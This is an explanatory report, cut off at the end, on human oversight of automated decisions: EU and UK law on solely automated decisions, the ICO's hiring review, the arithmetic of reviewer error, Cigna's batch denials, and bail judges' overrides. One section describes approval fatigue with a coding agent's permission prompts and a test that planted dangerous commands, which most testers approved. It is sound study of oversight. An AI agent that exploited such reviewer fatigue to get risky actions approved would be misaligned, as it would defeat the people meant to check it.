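# Human oversight of AI decisions at scale: individual reviewers, citizen boards and crowds, and whether they work

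## What human oversight means and what the law asks for

Human oversight of AI means people monitoring, correcting, stopping or approving an automated system or its decisions. Companies and public bodies use such systems to sort job applications, set credit limits, assess benefit claims and suspend accounts. Lawmakers in many countries have responded by requiring a person to take part. That person's job may be to read one file before a letter goes out, watch a dashboard while a system decides thousands of cases, or vote on whether to buy the system.

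Recruitment shows where these oversight jobs fit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on automated hiring in March 2026. Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK, takes an assessment of personality traits the company wants. Suppose one applicant scores badly and is rejected. People could have stepped in at four points.

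Before the company used the tool, people chose it and set the weight it gives to each trait. At that stage, managers, staff representatives or an outside panel could have refused the purchase or insisted on a trial. Their decision affects every applicant, but they make it without knowing anything about this particular applicant.

A hiring manager could have looked at the file between the score and the rejection. A process has a *human in the loop* if a person must act before each decision takes effect. The manager might read the applicant's answers and offer an interview despite the score. This is an *override*, a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended or decided. To save time, the company could use *deferral*, in which the tool passes only doubtful cases to the manager and settles the rest itself.

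A *human on the loop* can watch the tool as it runs and step in, for instance by pausing it when rejections suddenly double. Staff can also check a sample of past decisions to estimate how often the tool errs. This *sampling audit* will probably not help the applicant in the example, whose file would have to be in the sample, but it can expose a fault that affects hundreds of files and that a manager reading them one at a time would miss.

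After the rejection, the applicant can object and ask a person to review the decision. This reviewer at least has a reason to study the file, but sees only the files of people who object. Applicants who don't know that a machine made the decision have little reason to object.

A person can be present at any of these points without improving the outcome. A manager may accept every low score because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output, or miss its errors, because it came from the system. A manager may also override the system often and mostly make decisions worse. The company can prove that a reviewer was present with a log of who clicked what, but to prove that the reviewer improved the outcome, it would have to compare decisions made with and without the reviewer. Hardly any of the legal texts below require that comparison.

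### Three kinds of policy

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most useful survey of these rules. It covers 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so the survey excludes citizen panels and public reviews of a whole system.

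Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Their model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits such decisions by default, as do Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa. Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but require protections for the people affected. The most common protection is a right to have a person reconsider the decision, which twelve of the policies spell out.

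Fourteen documents insist on human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal agencies to leave the final decision to a person where the likely impact is high or very high. Most of the fourteen, though, defend the use of a particular tool, partly on the grounds that people can override it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model that predicts whether child welfare services will remove a child from home within two years, and the county stresses that supervisors keep "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. Northpointe, the developer of the COMPAS score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that the score can be wrong and told staff to override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted COMPAS scores in sentencing in 2016 on the basis that judges would use their discretion.

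The remaining seven require that human input be "meaningful", because a company can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to press a button. Washington State, for example, allows public agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three components in them: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the system's recommendation. Green doubts that people can reliably do what any of the three kinds of policy expects of them. This report returns to that objection later, with the experimental evidence.

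### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The right applies only when there is a decision that has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, and no human really took part in making it.

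As an exception, a firm may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to "special category" data, which includes data on health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Although the law is worded as a right, regulators and the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition that binds firms even when nobody invokes it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the court also held that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

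Whether a decision is "solely" automated therefore matters a great deal, and misjudging it can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The two sides thus disagree over whether a person was involved at all.

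Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed loosening it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also resisted that change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, describes a compromise text that kept the prohibition but eased the contract exception, so that a firm could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will start only when its members have agreed theirs. The original Article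 22 remains in force for now.

### The British replacement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with four new articles. These took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

- **Article 22A** defines the terms. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.
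- **Article 22B** keeps restrictions for special category data. A firm may use such data in a significant, solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The article also bars such decisions, whatever the data, where the firm's legal ground for processing is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of purposes that Parliament approved in advance.
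- **Article 22C** sets the safeguards for every significant decision that a machine makes alone. The firm must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest the result.
- **Article 22D** lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, and add to the safeguards.

For most data, then, a British employer no longer needs applicants' consent, a contractual necessity or a specific law to reject them by machine, though it still needs an ordinary legal ground for using their data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The law's protection for rejected applicants has shifted from restrictions before the decision to an appeal after it.

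### The EU AI Act

The data protection rules apply to individual decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the system and the organisation around it. The Act requires oversight of "high-risk" systems whether or not a person takes part in each decision. The high-risk list includes tools for recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions, public benefits, policing and border control. The Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, the firm that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

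Article 14 concerns design, and its duties fall mainly on the provider. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider either builds these measures in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police, migration and border authorities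 from this requirement.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. If a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

An employer could satisfy much of this by having a trained employee watch the hiring tool, with the power to switch it off. But the employer might still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, because that employee does not take part in each rejection.

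The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and Council agreed to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, so there is no record yet of how Articles 14 and 26 work in practice.

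### What counts as meaningful

The UK regulator, the ICO, has made the fullest official attempt to say what a reviewer must do. On 31 March 2026 it published draft guidance on the new articles, including the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making).

The draft first narrows what counts as a decision. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card the shop does not accept is only applying a rule that a person made. The same is true of the yes-or-no questions that open many job applications, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. A system that refuses a lease after weighing a tenant's letting history and payment behaviour has made a decision. That decision is significant because it affects access to housing, whereas a video service's recommendations usually are not. If a firm cannot tell which of its many similar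 decisions will significantly affect someone, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

For involvement to be meaningful, the person should meet five criteria, which the draft says are not exhaustive:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
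- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

As well as having authority, the reviewer must look at the decision before the firm applies it to anyone. If a bank's system sets credit limits and staff look at a case only when a customer challenges it, people had no meaningful involvement in the original decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. But if a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the records and decides to issue a warning, a human has made that decision.

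Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and the firm should keep a record of how they were involved. The ICO reasons that ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement.

This is hard to fault as a reading of the statute, because Article 22A concerns "the taking of the decision", and a careful look at one applicant's file does nothing for the next applicant. But it conflicts with the reason firms buy these tools. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the company with 10,000 applications would need 1,667 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee, to fill 100 places. At twenty seconds a file the total falls to 56 hours, but nobody can weigh a set of written answers against a CV in that time. A more accurate tool would not reduce the work either, because someone must still review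 every decision, however few are wrong. The company might learn far more about the tool's errors by examining 500 rejections thoroughly, but the other 9,400 would still count in law as solely automated.

These criteria are still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator, the ICO, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version in its list of guidance in development. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called the guidance forthcoming on 13 November, and no final text had appeared by early December. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, is due to follow. It is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

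### What the regulator found among employers

Alongside the draft guidance, the regulator published the hiring report that the opening example comes from. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about how they used automated recruitment tools. Most of the employers believed that the tools only supported decisions made by people. According to the ICO chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

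Typically the tool gave each candidate a "fit" score, and the employer required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and manually choose who went through to the next stage. This nominally put a human in the loop, but the problem was how managers divided their time when there were many candidates. One case study in the chapter describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and also lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each one.

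Within a single hiring round, then, the score determines which candidates get human judgment. A strong candidate whom the tool has underrated lands among the reds, whose applications nobody reads. The manager is therefore well placed to notice candidates the tool has overrated, but badly placed to notice those it has wrongly rejected.

Because the employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, they did not properly tell candidates about them or put the legal safeguards in place, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. The old Article 22 still applied at the time, so a rejection that no person had considered was unlawful, even with safeguards, unless an exception applied.

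It is unclear how widely the finding applies. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the report, says that the work was not an audit or investigation. Employers willing to show a regulator how they hire are probably not the most careless, which would suggest that the practice is at least as common elsewhere. A survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, found that 37% automated rejections entirely. The ICO examined procedures but not outcomes, so its evidence that people were absent from many rejections does not show whether the employers would have hired better, or more fairly, if the managers had read every red file.

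The ICO now lets employers either reorganise the work so that someone gives real consideration to every candidate, including the low scorers, or accept that the tool is deciding and provide the Article 22C safeguards. For the company with 10,000 applicants, the first option would take about the year of reading calculated above. Under the second, the tool scores and rejects applicants, and a person gets involved only when an applicant objects.

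## How many decisions people can check, and how well

One extra employee could read every application at a company that receives 10,000 a year. If a bank or online platform makes one million automated decisions a day and wants a person to spend three minutes on each, it needs 50,000 hours of work every day. If each reviewer can manage six hours of reviewing a day, that requires about 8,300 reviewers on duty. If the system also runs at weekends and reviewers work five days a week, the firm needs to employ about 11,700.

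*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, states that proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one output properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Hiring, training and better tools raise C, but slowly, and V can grow much faster.

A firm that lets V outgrow C and won't slow the system down has to cut L. Patent examiners, for example, get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted, and *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that promoted examiners search less, grant more patents, and grant weaker ones. Agreeing with an AI system is the reviewer's equivalent of granting a patent.

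In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

### When review does more harm than good

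The firm could instead review a sample properly. Suppose the system makes a million decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If reviewers examine a random 5% of all cases, they see 50,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Their *detection rate* is the share of the wrong decisions they see that they correct. If it is 60%, they fix 300. Their *false alarm rate* is the share of the correct decisions they see that they wrongly change. If it is 5%, they wrongly change 2,475 of the 49,500 correct decisions.

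The day therefore ends with 12,175 wrong decisions instead of 10,000, after 2,500 hours of work. Reviewing all million cases would make things worse, fixing 6,000 errors and creating 49,500. This happens even though reviewers catch most errors and leave 95% of correct decisions alone, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

The general condition takes a few lines to derive. Let *e* be the system's error rate among the cases under review, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Let *B* be the benefit of fixing a wrong decision and *H* the harm of spoiling a correct one. A reviewed case is wrong with probability *e*, and the reviewer then fixes it with probability *d*, so the expected benefit per case is *e* × *d* × *B*. By the same reasoning, the expected harm is (1 − *e*) × *f* × *H*. Review does more good than harm if the benefit is larger, which rearranges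 to:

*d* / *f* > [(1 − *e*) / *e*] × (*H* / *B*)

In the example, *d* / *f* is 12, but it needs to be above 99 if the two mistakes matter equally. The table gives the thresholds for other error rates under the same assumption.

| Error rate among reviewed cases | *d* / *f* must exceed | Highest tolerable false alarm rate at 60% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
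| 1% | 99 | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

An upgrade that cuts a system's errors from 10% to 1% can thus turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even though the reviewer works as before. The firm can avoid this by sending people only the doubtful cases, where errors are more common. In the example, review breaks even when the system is wrong in about 7.7% of the cases reviewers see.

Review can also be worthwhile when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If reviewers check only an insurer's refusals, for example, a missed error leaves a patient with a bill that the insurer should have paid, while a wrongly overturned refusal makes the insurer pay a bill it didn't owe. If the patient's loss matters more than 8.25 times as much as the insurer's, the 300 corrections outweigh the 2,475 mistakes. How much more it matters can't be settled with accuracy data, because that is a judgment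 about who should bear the errors. The benefit also has to cover the reviewers' wages.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A detection rate depends both on how well a reviewer can tell wrong decisions from correct ones and on how readily the reviewer objects. Signal detection theory separates the two. The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks, on a single scale. These impressions follow a bell curve around a low average for correct decisions and a similar curve around a higher average for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two kinds of decision apart at all. The reviewer objects whenever an impression passes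 some cutoff, so a lower cutoff catches more errors but also leads the reviewer to object to more correct decisions.

A reviewer who detects 60% of errors and objects to 5% of correct decisions has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to find the best cutoff for objecting, based on the reviewer's sensitivity, how common errors are, and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 1% of decisions are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as spoiling a correct decision, this reviewer should object only to glaring cases. They would then detect about 7% of errors and object to about 0.04% of correct decisions. Out of 50,000 files, reviewers would fix 35 errors and spoil 19 correct decisions. No other cutoff would improve on this net gain of fewer than 20 decisions for 2,500 hours of work.

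Reviewers with a d′ of 3 who use the best cutoff correct 244 wrong decisions and spoil 60 right ones. Telling them to overrule the machine more often only moves their cutoff. To raise d′, a manager has to help them tell right decisions from wrong ones, for example by giving them more time, a fuller file or better training.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who receive AI advice but uses its terms differently. There, a "hit" means accepting correct advice, and a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice, that is, failing to catch an error.

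### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer's detection rate varies, though the calculations above treat it as fixed. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of people watching dials and searching pictures.

Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) investigated why radar operators missed targets during long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and had to respond whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. It applies most directly to a human on the loop who watches a live dashboard for a sudden fault. File reviewers get tired too, but a case file stays available until they have finished with it, so Mackworth's percentages are a poor guide to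 how many errors they will miss.

The *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is more worrying for file review. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses came from pressing "no" out of habit, and found that the effect largely vanished when people could correct their last answer. But the effect also appears among professionals doing real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare.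 Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in this set, compared with 12% when they read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer.

This effect probably carries over to files. Someone who has agreed with the last 99 decisions has good reason to expect the next one to be right, so they will stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before objecting. By the arithmetic above, that is sensible if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, but it does damage where a missed error is much worse, as with cancer. The size of the effect in files is harder to predict, because a tool in a suitcase is somewhere in the picture, whereas the fact that shows a benefit refusal to be wrong may be missing from the file.

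Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control, explains why better machines don't remove the problem. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check the machine's work. The operator also has to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, which tends to be the hard cases. Bainbridge was writing about plants where an operator may have to take over within minutes. A file reviewer usually has more time, but must also check a system that the employer bought because it was supposed to be better or cheaper than people.

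### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-known case of reviewers spending almost no time on each decision comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Laws and regulations in many US states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the insurer rejects them on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list and flagged mismatches for denial. Doctors employed by Cigna as medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

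According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At three minutes a claim, it would have taken 15,000 hours, or roughly 60 doctors doing nothing else for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had previously paid many of these small claims without review, because reviewing them cost more than paying them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

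A doctor who signs every denial without reading it has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of zero. Each letter carries a doctor's signature, but the outcomes are the same as if the software had decided alone.

Cigna called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors". In its public reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the check happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. It also says that 94% of the claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, and that the process "does not involve algorithms". Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time. The 94% figure counts claims whose codes matched. Cigna's reply doesn't include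 how often doctors looked at a mismatched claim and decided to pay it, which is needed to judge their reviews.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. On the evidence before the court, three of the six patients had never had a claim processed by PxDx. But the order let stand an allegation that Cigna breached its duties to plan members. The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they used the system. The judge held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm make the decision, even if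 a medical director "pushes the button".

This ruling came before any trial and took most of the patients' allegations as true, so it does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an algorithm and disputed the account of the 1.2-second reviews. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a March 2027 deadline to finish written arguments on whether the suit can proceed as a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

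### Agents that ask for permission

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's instructions, and may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user may have to answer these requests perhaps hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts, according to an earlier count reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

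Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To measure how often reviewers catch dangerous commands, someone has to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and in each session replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

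The experiment has weaknesses. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with, in which case fatigue explains less of the drop. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the automated check, so the results show which caught more but not which did more good on balance. The company also had a commercial reason to publish the results, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many users. Still, 13.6% is so low that better testing conditions would have to raise it enormously to make the prompts a dependable safeguard.

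Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and concern something the user cares about. At some point, 62% of users have either switched off the permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Claude Code now leaves routine approvals to the automated check by default, and goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

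Reviewing the agent's finished code does not replace reviewing its commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action such as reading a private file may leave no trace in the code. Finished code is also hard to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks on screen but broke a written requirement. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

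Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but their checks were often poorly suited to finding the defect. In one task, the defective code kept a running total of charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would immediately show that the balance wasn't zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see the problem.

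People seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall rate of 39% may overstate how well people review, because four of every six tasks contained some defect. Users would have far less reason to check an agent that rarely fails, although a professional working on a familiar codebase might check more carefully than these participants did.

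### Losing the skill to supervise

In this study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though the top group had only seven people and the bottom one six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The ability to do the task apparently helped, and people may lose that ability if they hand the task over. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

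Bainbridge argued in 1983 that plant operators' skills fade without practice, and that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand. Their successors will never have run it by hand. If a company replaces its claims staff with software and keeps a few of them as reviewers, the arrangement may work well for several years, until those people retire.

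Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the fall. It is plausible that the doctors also became worse at supervising the AI, but the study only measured how well they found growths themselves.

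Practice is the obvious way to keep reviewers able to catch faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes that reviewers regularly do the task unaided and that managers plant faults to test whether reviewers still catch them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests reserving a share of decisions for people and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeded that load, the organisation would have to slow the system, pause some agents or add reviewers. Practice also takes reviewers' time, so a firm already short of it has to choose between checking current decisions and keeping its staff able to check future ones.

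## What happens when officials can override an algorithm

The easiest way to monitor reviewers is to track their *override rate*, which is how often they overrule the system, because software can log both its recommendation and the final decision. But this rate is a poor guide to whether the reviewers are useful. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is really checking it, and reviewers who often overrule the system may be catching errors or creating them.

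The override rate is *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer reverses and *f* is the share of correct decisions the reviewer reverses. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. One reviewer corrects 80 of the wrong decisions but also reverses 18 correct ones. Another reverses 98 decisions at random, which corrects about 10 errors and overturns about 88 correct decisions. Both have an override rate of 9.8%, but the first leaves 38 wrong decisions and the second leaves about 178.

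A low override rate can be misleading, because staff may accept an algorithm's decisions without trusting them. In Poland, a 2014 reform introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Job centre staff had the final say. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that staff accepted 99.4% of the profiles, even when they knew that a profile was wrong. Yet in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider each profile, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

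The official rate also missed some of what staff did. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks sometimes worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this because they had to translate a jobseeker's spoken answers into set options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. Choosing a different option might change the jobseeker's profile, and nobody would count that as an override.

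### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether overrides improve results, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without them, and part of that information is usually missing. In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing, the court learns whether the defendant comes back for trial and stays out of trouble. But when the judge jails someone despite a recommendation to release, nobody can know what that person would have done if released.

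Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. It arises wherever a decision prevents anyone from seeing the result of the alternative. An employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and a bank doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. Released defendants may be a poor guide to how jailed defendants with the same risk score would have behaved, because the judge may have considered facts that the score leaves out. For example, the judge may have jailed one of two people with identical scores because that person had threatened a witness.

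*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes another difficulty. Officials may have aims that the algorithm ignores, which is called the *omitted payoff problem*. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence may be punishing a serious crime rather than mispredicting the risk. Bail suits this kind of research because judges in some places must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence.

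### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies one such place, a large city in the mid-Atlantic US. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm uses facts such as age and criminal record to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for anyone with the highest rearrest score, which is about 16% of cases. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of jail recommendations, or 18% overall.

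Some judges override the algorithm only because they are more lenient or more severe than its designers. A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them might get into trouble even if the judge is no worse at telling who is dangerous. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

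Court records contain the judges' misconduct rate but not the algorithm's, because judges jailed some of the low-scoring defendants the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated the algorithm's rate from the differences between judges. Within each shift, the court assigned cases more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. Among the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores, one judge might release 85%, another 92% and another 98%. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate for this group and extended the line of best fit to 100%, where no one is jailed and no outcome is hidden. That point gives the misconduct rate for the whole group. They repeated this for other score cutoffs to cover the range of the judges' actual release rates, from just above 70% to over 95%, and then corrected for chance variation in each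 judge's figures.

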